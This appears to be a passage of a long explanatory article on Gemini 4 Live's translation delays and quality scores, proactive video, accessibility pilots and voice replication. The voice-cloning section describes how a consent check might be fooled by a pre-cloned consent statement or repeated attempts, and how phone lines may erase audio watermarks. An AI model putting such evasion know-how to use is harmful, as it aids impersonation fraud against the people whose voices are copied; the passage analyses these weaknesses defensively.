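Google DeepMind defines the two delays in its June card for 3.5 Live Translate. The initial wait is the time from the start of the original speech to the start of the translated speech, both marked by voice activity detection. To measure the ongoing lag, software matches each original word to its translation and times the gap from the end of the original word to the start of the translated one. Google reports the average gap over all matched words.

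| Google's evaluation | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial wait | 3.20 s | 1.83 s | 43% shorter |
| Ongoing lag | 4.00 s | 4.81 s | 20% longer |
| Translation quality (out of 1) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 higher |

A lag of 4.81 seconds means that a typical word arrives in translation 4.81 seconds after the speaker says it, not that each word adds another 4.81 seconds of delay.

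The two delays are measured from different points, but they can be roughly converted. If the first translated word matches the first word spoken, and that word lasts 0.4 seconds, the new model starts about 1.4 seconds behind the speaker and averages 4.8 seconds behind. The old model started 2.8 seconds behind and averaged 4.0. The new model's delay therefore grows much more after it starts translating.

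The German sentence shows how this could happen. A translator can safely say "I" after a second and then pause until it hears "storniert". Its initial wait would be short, but the listener would still learn about the cancellation only after the German verb. This resembles the openers in Gemini 4 Live, except that "I" is part of the translation.

Google may also have deliberately made the model wait longer mid-sentence. GeekRadar writes that Google reports better results for language pairs with very different word order, such as English and Hindi, and waiting longer is one way to get them. Longer translations would also increase the lag. The averages don't separate these causes.

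In a conversation, the new model's longer average lag partly offsets its shorter initial wait. Suppose a German customer asks a waiter a question through the translator, and the last English word begins 4.81 seconds after the customer finishes speaking. The waiter starts to answer half a second later, and the German translation begins 1.83 seconds after that, so the customer has waited 7.14 seconds. With the old model, the customer would wait 4.00 + 0.5 + 3.20, or 7.70 seconds. The new model therefore saves only about half a second per exchange, although its initial wait is 1.37 seconds shorter. The saving will vary because the last word of a question won't always have the average lag.

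GeekRadar points out that the quick start also shows people that the phone is picking up the other speaker. Someone who hears nothing for three seconds may repeat themselves, and the model then has two versions of the sentence to translate.

### What the quality score measures

Google scores translation quality with AutoMQM, in which a language model finds the errors in a translation and sorts them by type. It automates MQM, a method professional translators use to mark errors by hand. MQM also grades errors by severity, and in a common version the penalty is one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

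The 0.64 is therefore not the percentage of words or sentences that the model got right. The scale is useful for comparing two models on the same speech, and the new model scores higher. But a rise of 0.10 could come from fewer serious mistakes or from many fewer clumsy phrases. Under the common weights, fixing five awkward word choices improves the score as much as translating "cancelled" correctly once.

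Quality and timing also have separate scores. A perfect translation that arrives ten seconds late loses no points on AutoMQM, even if the conversation has moved on.

Automatic judges may also miss problems with the sound. In *SimulS2ST-Omni*, the judge rates a speech recognition transcript, so it misses sarcasm and any swallowed syllable that the software filled in. Google measures some of this separately. Its June card lists choppy audio, unintended noises and "voice drift", a gradual change in the translated voice during a session.

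Some evidence suggests that automatic scores are good enough for ranking. In the same study, people rated translations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, fidelity and adequacy, without knowing which system had produced them. Their ratings and the automatic scores both rose as the researchers allowed the model more delay. This supports using automatic scores to compare settings of one model, but is weaker support for using them to compare different companies' models, or languages in which the judge is less accurate.

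### Twelve language pairs out of thousands

The evaluation used 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs, including English to Hindi, English to Japanese and German to English. If Google divided the segments evenly, each pair had 125.

Google says the model covers more than 70 languages. Seventy languages make 4,830 pairs, counting each direction separately, and twelve pairs are about 0.25% of that total. The average is of very little use to a tourist who needs Thai translated into Polish, especially since all three pairs named above include English, the language with the most training data.

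The average can also hide differences between the 12. Translation from German may have improved much more or much less than translation into Hindi. A developer who plans to use one pair should record an hour of typical speech in the source language and have a bilingual colleague mark the translation errors.

Google ran the evaluation itself, through the Live API. GeekRadar notes that the results don't show that the timing would be the same on every phone or in every room. A slow mobile connection would increase both delays.

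### Speaker similarity and the frontier

Google also claims that the new model has the highest speaker similarity, the most natural voice and the fastest start, according to McNeal. Speaker similarity measures how much the translated voice resembles the original speaker's. The usual method is to convert both voices into lists of numbers with speaker-recognition software and calculate how close the lists are. Ranking first means that the translated voice was closer to the original than the competitors' voices were, but not necessarily close enough for a friend to recognise.

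Copying each speaker's voice helps the listener tell who said what when several people are talking, but it doesn't make the translation more accurate.

McNeal reports that Google places the model on the "Pareto frontier" of quality and latency. A model is on this frontier if no other model beats it on one of the two without doing worse on the other, so a slower model could still translate better than Google's.

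How Gemini 4 Live Translate compares with its predecessor depends on which delay the chart uses. If the chart uses the initial wait, the new model does better on both translation quality and delay. With the ongoing lag, it still translates better but stays further behind the speaker, so someone following a fast commentary in an easy language pair might reasonably prefer the old model.

### When the model hears itself

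A phone that plays a translation aloud also picks it up with its microphone. For example, an English speaker and a Hindi speaker might share a phone in two-way mode, in which the model detects the language and translates into the other one. The English speaker says "The table is ready," and the phone plays the Hindi translation. If the model treats that audio as the second person's reply, it translates it back into English. In the worst case, the loop continues until someone covers the microphone.

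When there is only one target language, the model can avoid the loop by ignoring speech already in that language. Google also offers the opposite setting, in which the model repeats such speech so that the listener gets an unbroken audio stream. This setting is called echoing the target language, but it is unrelated to echo from a loudspeaker. According to Google DeepMind, background noise could cause unwanted sounds in the output of 3.5 Live Translate when the setting was on.

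The standard way to remove loudspeaker echo is to estimate how the audio a device is playing will sound when it reaches the microphone, then subtract that estimate from the recording. Walls, cheap loudspeakers and a hand moving over the phone all make the estimate less accurate, so some echo usually remains.

Simultaneous translation is a hard case for this technique. In an ordinary call, people mostly take turns, so the software can turn the microphone down while the other side is talking. A simultaneous translator talks over the speaker almost all the time. The software can delete part of the speaker's next sentence if it removes too much sound, or let the model translate its own output if it removes too little. The translation is also supposed to sound like the speaker, which makes the two voices harder to separate.

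TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live Translate* says that with Google's new automatic echo reduction, the model is better at ignoring its own echo, which suggests that part of the improvement may be in the model and not only in the sound processing. GeekRadar says more cautiously that the feature reduces the chance of the app translating its own voice. Neither source reports how often the problem occurred before or after the change.

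Headphones are still the safer choice. In June, Google also began giving Android users a listening mode that plays the translation through the phone's earpiece, as in a normal call. The sound is too quiet to cause much trouble, but only one person can hear it.

### Rival translators

OpenAI sells the translation model GPT-Realtime-Translate, Alibaba has Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate, and ByteDance has Seed LiveInterpret 2.0. The open model *Babelfish* translates speech between English and Chinese, but it produces only text and never revises it.

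*A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) tested ByteDance's service on recorded conference talks and found delays of 5.3 seconds from English into Chinese, 7.9 into German and 9.4 into Japanese. Meta's older SeamlessStreaming was seven seconds faster into Japanese, with a delay of 2.4 seconds, and scored less than three points lower on an automatic quality measure (42.9, compared with 45.5 for ByteDance's service).

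In a second test, of translation from French, German, Portuguese and Spanish into English, ByteDance's service again translated best, but its delay was more than two seconds longer than that of SeamlessStreaming or a third model, Hibiki-Zero.

Google's 4.81-second delay is shorter than ByteDance's delays on the conference talks, but the tests may have used different speech and defined delay differently, so the figures don't establish that Gemini is quicker. The study of conference talks also found that delays varied more when translating out of English than into it, so an average over 12 language pairs is a poor guide to the delay for any one of them.

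### Human interpreters

Conference interpreters also trail the speaker, typically by an average of around two to four seconds, and by more when a sentence's verb comes at the end. Researchers call this lag the ear-voice span. Gemini 4 Live Translate is probably somewhat slower. Comparing the figures directly slightly understates the difference, because researchers often measure the ear-voice span from the start of the original word, while Google measures from the end. Gemini's lag would be a little over five seconds if measured from the start.

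Interpreters catch up by leaving out repetitions, shortening long phrases and using what they know about the meeting to predict the verb. An interpreter who has heard the customer apologise will expect "storniert" long before the speaker says it. A language model can predict in the same way, but an interpreter who gets lost can also ask the speaker to repeat the sentence.

The comparison with an interpreter is a bit unfair, since most people who use Google Translate in a restaurant would otherwise manage without one, for example by pointing at the menu.

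### Errors with serious consequences

The same word-order problem that can lose someone a restaurant table can reverse an instruction in a hospital. A German doctor might say "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten heute Abend nicht", literally "Take the tablets this evening not." Everything before the last word is a complete instruction to take them. At the speaking rate used above, the doctor would still be on the fifth word, "heute", after 1.83 seconds, the new model's average initial wait. A good translator would wait or start with "About the tablets", and Gemini may well do so. Google's average score doesn't show whether it does, because errors are weighted by their severity as translation mistakes, not by their effect on the patient. A wrong dose and a wrong table number could each count as one major error.

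The ongoing lag can also cause misunderstandings when people point at things. If the doctor holds up one box and says "twice a day", then picks up another and says "only if you're in pain", the patient may hear "twice a day" while looking at the second box and mix up the instructions, even though the translation is correct. The doctor can prevent this by waiting for the translation to finish before picking up the next box.

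In a police interview or a courtroom, a model translating live might drop "I think" from "I think it was him" to keep up with the speaker, which would make an uncertain identification sound certain. A natural-sounding voice makes such an omission harder to notice, because it sounds just as confident when the translation is wrong.

The model produces text as well as speech, so a clinic or a lawyer can check names, numbers and negatives on a screen before relying on them. It also helps to ask the patient to explain the instruction in their own words. If a patient who was told not to take the tablets tonight says they will, the doctor can correct the misunderstanding in time.

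## Proactive video and on-screen answers in early use

Gemini 4 Live has two new visual features, proactive video and visual responses. With proactive video, the model watches a camera or screen feed and speaks without waiting for a question. Visual responses show text and pictures on screen alongside a spoken answer in Search Live. McNeal lists proactive video as a feature for developers, so most people will be able to use it only if an app includes it. Anyone who uses Search Live will get visual responses once the rollout reaches them.

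### Answers on the screen

According to Schwartz, Google gives product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions as examples of what the screen might show. Users can keep talking while they look at these, and can follow links to websites.

A screen helps most when an answer has many parts. Comparing three phones on price, weight, battery life and screen size takes 12 facts. At eight words each, that is almost 40 seconds of speech, and the listener may have forgotten the first phone's price by the end. With a table on the screen, the spoken answer only needs to include a recommendation.

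The pictures probably come from Google Search rather than the model, since Gemini 4 Live outputs only audio and text. If so, developers who want something similar in their own apps will have to build the display themselves. The spoken and on-screen answers could then also differ, for example about when a shop closes.

Schwartz's article includes a video of the feature in use. Such a demonstration shows that the feature can work on a question someone chose, but not how often the visuals fit the question or whether they arrive in time on an ordinary phone connection.

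### How proactive video works

In an ordinary Live API session, the model waits for the user to finish a turn, so images alone don't make it speak. If a cook points a phone at a pan of milk and says nothing, the model stays silent even if the milk boils over.

Proactive video adds a second trigger. According to AlternativeTo, the model analyses the live feed and responds when the scene changes. A session might go like this:

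1. The developer writes an instruction such as "Warn the user if the milk is about to boil over. Otherwise stay silent."
2. The app sends camera images throughout the session.
3. The model checks each new image against the instruction and what it has already seen.
4. It either stays silent or speaks, and the cook can then ask a question as usual.

The instruction in step 1 is an assumption based on proactive audio, the older setting that lets the model ignore irrelevant speech. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* says developers can have the model respond only when a user prompts it or certain topics come up. Pydantic recommends the same setting for apps that react to a camera, so proactive video may be an extension of that setting.

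Google's documentation describes proactive audio as an on/off setting, with no way to adjust how readily the model speaks. If proactive video works the same way, a developer whose app interrupts too often will have to reword the instruction and test again.

The details will probably also change during the preview. The documentation for proactive audio is already inconsistent. Google tells developers to use the v1beta version of its interface, while Pydantic says only v1alpha supports the setting.

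A developer who wants more control could use separate software to watch the camera and report to the model through a background tool call. With Gemini 3.8 Live, the developer can choose whether the result interrupts the model, waits until the conversation is idle or is added silently. The separate software can use an exact threshold, but it will only recognise the events it was built to detect.

### What one image a second misses

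It is unclear whether Gemini 4 Live raises the Live API's limit of one image a second. Firebase recommends images of 768 by 768 pixels and warns that the frame rate is unsuitable for uses that involve fast action, such as commentary on high-speed sport.

A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so the chance that any image shows it in the air is only 40%. The model would usually have to infer the fall from the broken glass in the next image.

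The frame rate also delays warnings. On average, an event happens half a second before the next image. If the model takes 0.39 seconds to start speaking, as it did on Big Bench Audio, the warning begins about 0.9 seconds after the event on average and 1.4 seconds at worst, excluding network delay. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers between one and two metres in that time, so a warning about an open cupboard door could come too late.

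Each connection lasts about ten minutes, according to Firebase, so an app that watches video for an hour would need at least six. It would also need context compression to get past the two-minute limit on video sessions.

### False alarms and missed events

Suppose the model scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely the milk is to boil over soon, and speaks when the score reaches a threshold. The scores are invented.

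| Time | What the camera shows | Score | Threshold of 0.7 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Steam clouds the lens | 0.75 | False alarm | Silent |
| 8:00 | Milk reaches the rim | 0.70 | Warning in time | Silent |
| 8:01 | Milk runs over the stove | 0.95 | Already warned | Warning too late |

The lower threshold gives the cook a false alarm at three minutes but also a warning at eight, in time to save the milk. The higher threshold avoids the false alarm, but the milk boils over. No threshold can avoid the false alarm and still save the milk, because the steam looks more like trouble than the milk does at the moment when a warning would help.

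If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed event)

If spilt milk is nine times as bad as a needless trip to the kitchen, the model should speak once the probability of a spill reaches 0.1. For an app that comments on someone's screen during a meeting, an interruption might be nine times as bad as a missed remark. That app would need a threshold of 0.9, so the two apps can't share a default.

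When an event is rare, most alerts can be false even if the model seldom makes mistakes. At one image a second, a model checks 3,600 images an hour. If it wrongly raised an alarm on 0.1% of them, it would produce 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the real event happened once an hour, nearly four in five alerts would be false, and the user would probably start to ignore them. Waiting for two suspicious images in a row would remove isolated mistakes, but it would delay every warning by a second and wouldn't prevent false alarms caused by steam, which stays on the lens.

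### Research on when a video model should speak

Researchers have trained models to decide image by image whether to speak. *VideoLLM-online* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict a "stay silent" token whenever an image needs no comment. Most images need none, so training made the model too quiet. The researchers corrected this by allowing silence only when the token's probability passed a threshold, and values between 0.5 and 0.8 worked well. The system processed a five-minute video at more than ten images a second on a single A100, a data-centre chip, so one image a second isn't a basic limit of the technology.

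*VideoLLM Knows When to Speak* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the decision between two parts of the model. One estimates how much new information an image contains, and the other estimates whether it is relevant to the user's request. A cat walking past the stove is new but irrelevant, yet a model that responds to any change in the scene would mention it.

Several benchmarks test the timing:

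- *StreamingBench* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) has 4,500 questions about 900 videos. In one of its 18 tasks, the model must say something when a particular event happens, and it gets credit only if it does so within two seconds. Most models couldn't speak unprompted, so the researchers repeatedly asked them whether it was time yet.
- *OVO-Bench* (2025) uses 644 videos and about 2,800 annotations with exact times. Some of its tasks require the model to hold back its answer until the video has shown enough evidence.
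- *ProactiveVideoQA* (2025) scores what the model says together with when it says it. In a user study, this agreed with people's preferences better than scores based on the text alone.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest among the models on *StreamingBench* overall, at about 67%, compared with 92% for people. That model is far older than Gemini 4 Live, so the gap may well have closed. The launch results that McNeal reports cover speech, tool use and translation, but not proactive video.

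These benchmarks are also easier than monitoring a real kitchen. Each timing question in *StreamingBench* has a moment when the model should speak, while a real camera may run for hours without showing anything the model should mention. For proactive video, the most useful figures would be the number of false alarms per hour and the share of events the model mentions in time, measured on long recordings where very little happens.

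### The pilot with Aira

Proactive descriptions could matter most to people who can't see what they might need to ask about. The Aira service connects blind and low-vision people with human visual interpreters, who describe what the user's camera shows. Google and Aira announced a joint pilot at Google's I/O conference in 2025, according to *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (Danielsen, 2025), published in the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind.

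The pilot's prototype is part of Project Astra, Google DeepMind's research on a general assistant. According to Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, the prototype describes what is in view as the camera moves, and it uses Google Maps, Photos and Lens to identify places and objects. Aira's users and interpreters helped adapt it.

Blind and low-vision people can apply to be "Trusted Testers" by joining a waiting list. Testers use the prototype in Aira's app, and Aira says its visual interpreters supervise for safety. Double Tap, a programme about technology for blind people, interviewed Aira's chief executive, Troy Otillio, about the ethics of proactive AI and why humans will remain central to the service (*Inside Aira’s AI Future with Google DeepMind*).

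Neither company appears to have published results from the pilot, such as an error rate or how often an interpreter had to step in. The pilot began more than a year before Gemini 4 Live came out, so early testers' experiences may not apply to the new model.

The supervision is sensible, but it limits what the pilot can show. If an interpreter corrects the prototype before a tester walks towards the wrong door, we don't learn what would have happened without the interpreter. Volunteers from a waiting list are also likely to be keener on new technology than most blind people. The numbers are also small. Even if testers completed 1,000 independent sessions without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, which is a lot for something people use every day.

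The pilot could directly measure the prototype's missed events and false alarms, using the judgment of trained interpreters as the standard. The interpreters could record each time they would have spoken but the prototype didn't, and each time it spoke but they wouldn't have.

### Hands-on tests and blind users' experience

No named tester seems to have published a hands-on review of proactive video in the first three days after launch, but there are some reviews of older Gemini camera features. In Double Tap's *Testing Out Google’s Gemini Vision Capabilities*, a listener, Brian Clark, asked Gemini to describe his surroundings. It listed two laptops, a keyboard, a mug, a red cable and a microphone on his desk, and later read aloud from his computer screen. The desk description took 28 words, or about 11 seconds of speech, but didn't say where anything was, so a blind person reaching for the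 mug would have to ask again.

Clark then walked down a hallway while Gemini described the doors. Google now warns against this kind of use for Guided Vision, a feature it added to the Gemini app in October. InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026) reports that Google tells people not to rely on it to navigate, spot obstacles or replace a cane.

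Like proactive video, Guided Vision describes a live camera view, but it is a finished feature for blind and low-vision users of Android phones, whereas proactive video is a tool for developers. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Guided Vision can tell users to pan right, tilt down or step back if the object they asked about is out of view. But users generally need some remaining vision to find the button that opens Gemini Live, according to *Apps that make a difference*, a guide to an earlier version by the British charity Sight Support West.

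AI descriptions are often too long. A University of Maryland study found that Be My AI, an app that describes photos, often gives blind users a long answer instead of the particular detail they need (reported in Mirchandani, 2026, *AI can describe a picture*). Long answers are worse when the model speaks unprompted, because many blind people listen for traffic and footsteps to stay safe, and a voice in their ear makes these harder to hear.

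Two diary studies suggest that satisfaction has risen as the models have improved. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications for Blind and Low Vision People* (Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2024), 16 people used a description app for two weeks and rated their satisfaction at 2.7 out of 5. In a 2025 study led by the same researcher, users of an app based on a newer kind of model gave an average rating of 4.15. That figure is rough because it comes from an early analysis of 60 diary entries by six people.

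The second study also found that participants trusted the app with high-stakes questions, including the dose of a medicine. This is a reason to be careful with proactive video, because people who trust the model's descriptions may also assume that nothing is wrong when it stays silent, even if it has missed something.

### People in front of the camera

Proactive video needs the camera to stay on, which affects people who never agreed to take part. At one image a second, an hour in a restaurant could produce 3,600 images of the other customers. According to Double Tap, Aira uses its users' data with their consent, but users can't consent on behalf of those customers.

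*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports interviews in cafés with 31 people who had been near someone wearing camera glasses. Most were indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses were different from other cameras mentioned that they were subtle and made recording easy. Some interviewees wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording.

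People may be more accepting when the camera helps someone with a visual impairment. *Up to a Limit?* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 62 sighted people and found them more willing to share some kinds of personal information with visually impaired users, especially if they could control how it was shared. But bystanders can't easily tell why a stranger is wearing camera glasses. They will have the same difficulty with Google's glasses, which use Gemini 4 Live to offer help based on what the camera captures.

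## Copying a voice: the feature, its safeguards and the evidence on misuse

Gemini 4 Live also offers voice replication, which uses a recording of a person to create a synthetic voice that imitates theirs. McNeal lists it as a feature for developers, so people can't yet copy their own voice in the Gemini app. A restaurant could use it to answer the phone in the owner's voice, but fraudsters could use the same kind of technology to impersonate someone in a call to a relative.

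### Preset, designed and replicated voices

The launch also brought more than 2,000 preset voices to AI Studio and the Live API, which had offered 30, according to Firebase. The new voices probably come from Google's library for its text-to-speech models. In *Gemini 3.8*, Loupia (2026) reported in September that those models had gone from 30 voices to over 2,000. The library includes regional varieties such as Scots English and Quebec French, so a restaurant in Glasgow could choose a local-sounding voice without copying anyone's. The new local accents in the Gemini app are also preset voices.

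Developers can also design a voice by describing it in words. One of Google's examples is a high-energy DJ from Melbourne. *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* (Keverenge and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google is working on a similar feature for ordinary Gemini users.

A designed voice needs no recording, so Google has no speaker's consent to check, but the voice could still resemble a real person's. OpenAI withdrew a preset voice called Sky in May 2024 after Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her, although OpenAI said it belonged to a different actress. Imitating a voice can also be illegal even without a recording of the person. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a US appeals court ruled that Bette Midler could sue over an advert in which another singer imitated her.

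### How a model copies a voice from a short recording

Older speech synthesisers needed hours of recordings from one person. Newer ones train on thousands of speakers and learn how voices differ, so they need only a short sample of a new one. A typical system works like this:

1. It converts the sample into audio tokens or into a list of numbers that describes the voice.
2. The model receives this together with the new words.
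3. The model predicts audio tokens that fit both the words and the sample.
4. A decoder turns the tokens into sound.

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang et al., 2023) describes Microsoft's VALL-E, which was trained on 60,000 hours of speech and could imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording. Google hasn't explained how replication works in Gemini 4 Live, but its developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, says its text-to-speech models "anchor on the audio reference first", which fits the steps above. The guide also warns that long written descriptions of a character make the voice drift.

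Half a minute of calm speech gives the model the speaker's pitch, accent and tone, but perhaps not their laugh or shout. The model has to base those sounds on what it learned about other people. A copied voice may therefore be convincing when confirming a booking but less so when expressing fear.

### Google's rules for the text-to-speech models

Google's published rules for voice replication date from September, when it released the feature for Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that the developer supplies a 30-second sample of the voice. The developer must also supply a recording in which the voice's owner gives consent, and Google's system checks that the same person speaks in both recordings before it creates the voice.

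Google blocks voice replication in AI Studio in several places, including the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois, according to *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026). Privacy law is probably one reason. Texas and Illinois both regulate the collection of voiceprints, which are measurements that identify a person by voice, and comparing two recordings may require making a voiceprint. In 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle privacy claims, some of which concerned voiceprints.

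A project can store up to 200 custom voices, each for one year. A developer who doesn't want Google to store the voice can instead keep a key to it that expires after seven days. A restaurant would have to plan for its stored voice expiring, and an annual renewal would be a good time to ask the owner or voice actor whether they still agree to its use.

Google's general policy on generative AI forbids fraud, impersonating someone in order to deceive, and using a person's biometrics without legally required consent. The policy applies even when the voice's owner has agreed to the copy. For example, a restaurant employee who agrees to have their voice copied for bookings hasn't given the restaurant permission to use the copy to phone their bank.

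### Whether the same rules apply to Gemini 4 Live

The September rules don't automatically cover Gemini 4 Live. At that time, Google's guide listed replication only for the two Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech models and described speech from the Live API as a separate capability. The documentation menu also placed the *Voice replication* page under text-to-speech.

The only detailed account of the voice replication rules for Gemini 4 Live is second-hand. *Gemini 4 Live支持自定义音色吗，能不能复刻自己声音？* (2026), an AI-written article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, says replication is open to Tier 3 projects and includes a spoken-consent check. Tiers depend on how much a developer has paid Google, and in 2025 Tier 3 required $1,000 of spending and 30 days since the first payment. Those requirements would deter someone who wanted to copy an ex-partner's voice on impulse, but not a criminal group that expects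 to steal far more than $1,000.

It would make sense for Google to use the same consent check for both. But the 30-second sample, the storage limits and the regional blocks are unconfirmed for Gemini 4 Live, and replication may not work for developers in London or Chicago.

Developers could hold conversations in a copied voice before December. Google's guide explains how to use its text-to-speech models in a cascade, though Gemini 4 Live should reply sooner.

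Gemini 4 Live Translate also imitates whoever is speaking, as part of translation, but it only repeats what that person said.

### What a consent check can prove

A matching consent recording is good evidence that both recordings contain the same voice, but weaker evidence that the person agreed. A fraudster with a recording of the victim could use another program to copy the voice, generate the consent statement in it, and submit the result to Google. However, a fraudster who can already make a good copy has less need for Google's model.

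The check can also make mistakes, and Google hasn't published an error rate. If it accepted 1% of recordings from the wrong speaker, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of passing at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. Google should therefore limit attempts as well as set a strict threshold.

OpenAI and ElevenLabs have used different checks. The rows for these two companies describe their rules in 2025, which may since have changed.

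| Service | Sample | Who could use it | Proof of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech | 30 seconds | Developers outside the blocked regions | Recording of spoken consent, matched to the sample |
| OpenAI custom voices | Up to 30 seconds | Customers OpenAI approved | Recording of a fixed consent statement |
| ElevenLabs instant cloning | One to two minutes recommended | Paying customers | User ticks a box |
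| ElevenLabs professional cloning | At least 30 minutes | Customers on higher plans | Speaker reads a text shown on the screen |

OpenAI's approval of each customer is the strictest barrier in the table. ElevenLabs' professional service requires the speaker to read a text they couldn't have prepared, which is harder to fake from old recordings than a fixed statement. Its instant service relied on the user's word. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed.

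### The SynthID watermark

SynthID is Google's watermark for AI-generated content. Google Cloud describes the audio version as "woven directly into the audio output". When Google introduced the audio version in 2023, the system converted the sound into a spectrogram (a picture of how strong each frequency is over time), added a pattern too faint to hear, and converted the spectrogram back into sound.

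Constantin reports that every clip from Google's Gemini Audio models carries a SynthID watermark. That presumably includes Gemini 4 Live's speech, since its model card is called Gemini 4 Audio. The watermark shows that Google's AI made the sound, but not whose voice it imitates or whether that person agreed. A voice without the watermark isn't necessarily real, because another company's model could have generated it.

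In November 2025, Google announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that it would expand public SynthID checks from images to video and audio. Audio checks arrived in the Gemini app in February 2026. Users have to upload a file, so they can check a suspicious call only if they recorded it.

Phone calls are a hard test for any audio watermark. An ordinary phone line carries 8,000 measurements a second at 8 bits each, a sixth as much data as Gemini's speech normally contains. It also removes every frequency above 4,000 hertz. The original can contain frequencies up to 12,000 hertz, so the call would erase any part of the watermark between those two limits.

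Google says it designed SynthID to survive added noise, MP3 compression and speed changes, but it hasn't published a detection rate for phone calls. Outside researchers have mostly tested other watermarks, whose software is public. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine watermarking methods against 22 kinds of attack, and none survived them all. This doesn't show that SynthID would fail on an ordinary call, but it is a reason to test it before relying on it.

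Replicated voices from the text-to-speech models also carry C2PA credentials, a signed record of how a file was made. These are easier to lose than a watermark, which is part of the sound, because they are attached to the file. A phone call transmits no file, and even before the sound reaches the phone network, the Live API streams it as chunks of raw audio, which have no obvious place for such a record.

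### Can people hear the difference?

Three experiments suggest that most people can't reliably recognise synthetic speech by ear, though none of them tested Gemini.

*Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 529 people could detect fake speech in English and Mandarin. Participants caught 73% of the fakes, and training helped only slightly. The fakes came from older models, each trained on many recordings of one speaker.

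*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested listeners on ElevenLabs copies of 220 speakers' voices. Listeners judged a real voice and its copy to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) used 80 voices, half of them human. Listeners judged 58% of the copies to be human, compared with 62% of the real voices. With an equal mix of real voices and copies, they would have been right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They judged only 41% of the synthetic voices that didn't copy anyone to be human.

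The listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, but a frightened parent on the phone usually has no such warning. But the listeners mostly heard strangers, whereas a parent may notice that a copy of their child's voice uses the wrong nickname. A bad phone connection would hide some of the copy's flaws, and a caller who claims to have been in a car crash has an excuse for sounding odd.

### Restoring speech and licensing voices

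For someone losing their speech to illness, a copied voice can be far better than a generic one. Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in July 2024 using an ElevenLabs copy of her earlier voice. In a trial at the University of California, Davis, a man with motor neurone disease used brain implants to produce text, which a computer read aloud in a copy of his voice from before the illness.

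Google's consent check could exclude people whose speech has already changed, because a new consent recording may not match the old sample, and people who can't speak, because they can't make a recording at all. A fair system would offer another route, such as written consent confirmed by a doctor. People with an early diagnosis should record both the sample and the consent statement while they still can.

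Businesses have good uses for voice replication too. A restaurant chain could pay one actor for the voice callers hear at every branch, and a teacher could license their voice to a language course.

However, people who agree to the use of a voice haven't agreed to everything it might be used to say. In May 2025, Epic Games added an AI version of Darth Vader to its game *Fortnite*, using Gemini to write the words and ElevenLabs to speak them in James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed, but players got the character to swear soon after the launch, and Epic had to fix it. A consent check on the voice can't prevent this, so the developer also has to control the model's words.

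### Laws in the United States and the European Union

As of December 2026, the US has no general federal law against copying someone's voice, and the relevant rules are spread across several laws. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people a national right over digital copies of their voice and appearance, but it appears not to have passed.

| Law | Applies from | Effect on copied or synthetic voices |
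|---|---|---|
| US rules on robocalls | February 2024 for AI voices | Calls with an AI voice generally need the recipient's prior consent |
| US rule on impersonation | April 2024 | Bans posing as a business or government body, but not as a relative |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | July 2024 | Protects a person's voice, including imitations, from unauthorised commercial use |
| Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act | 2008 | Requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint |
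| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | Large AI providers must add hidden marks to audio and offer a free detector |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | May 2018 | Requires a legal basis for using a recording of an identifiable person |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Requires disclosure of AI conversations and deepfakes, and machine-readable marks on synthetic audio |

If a restaurant in Ohio uses the model to phone customers and confirm their bookings, the robocall rules apply, so the restaurant should ask for permission to call when it takes a customer's number. A restaurant that uses the model only to answer incoming calls isn't making robocalls.

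A restaurant in Berlin that answers its phone with an AI has to make sure callers know they are talking to one, unless that is obvious, and it is less obvious when the AI uses a copy of the owner's voice. EU lawmakers have discussed giving older systems extra time to add machine-readable marks, but Gemini 4 Live wouldn't qualify because it came out four months after the August deadline.

These laws are most useful against companies that authorities can identify and find. Someone already committing fraud is unlikely to add a disclosure because the AI Act requires one.

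### Which safeguards would have stopped known frauds

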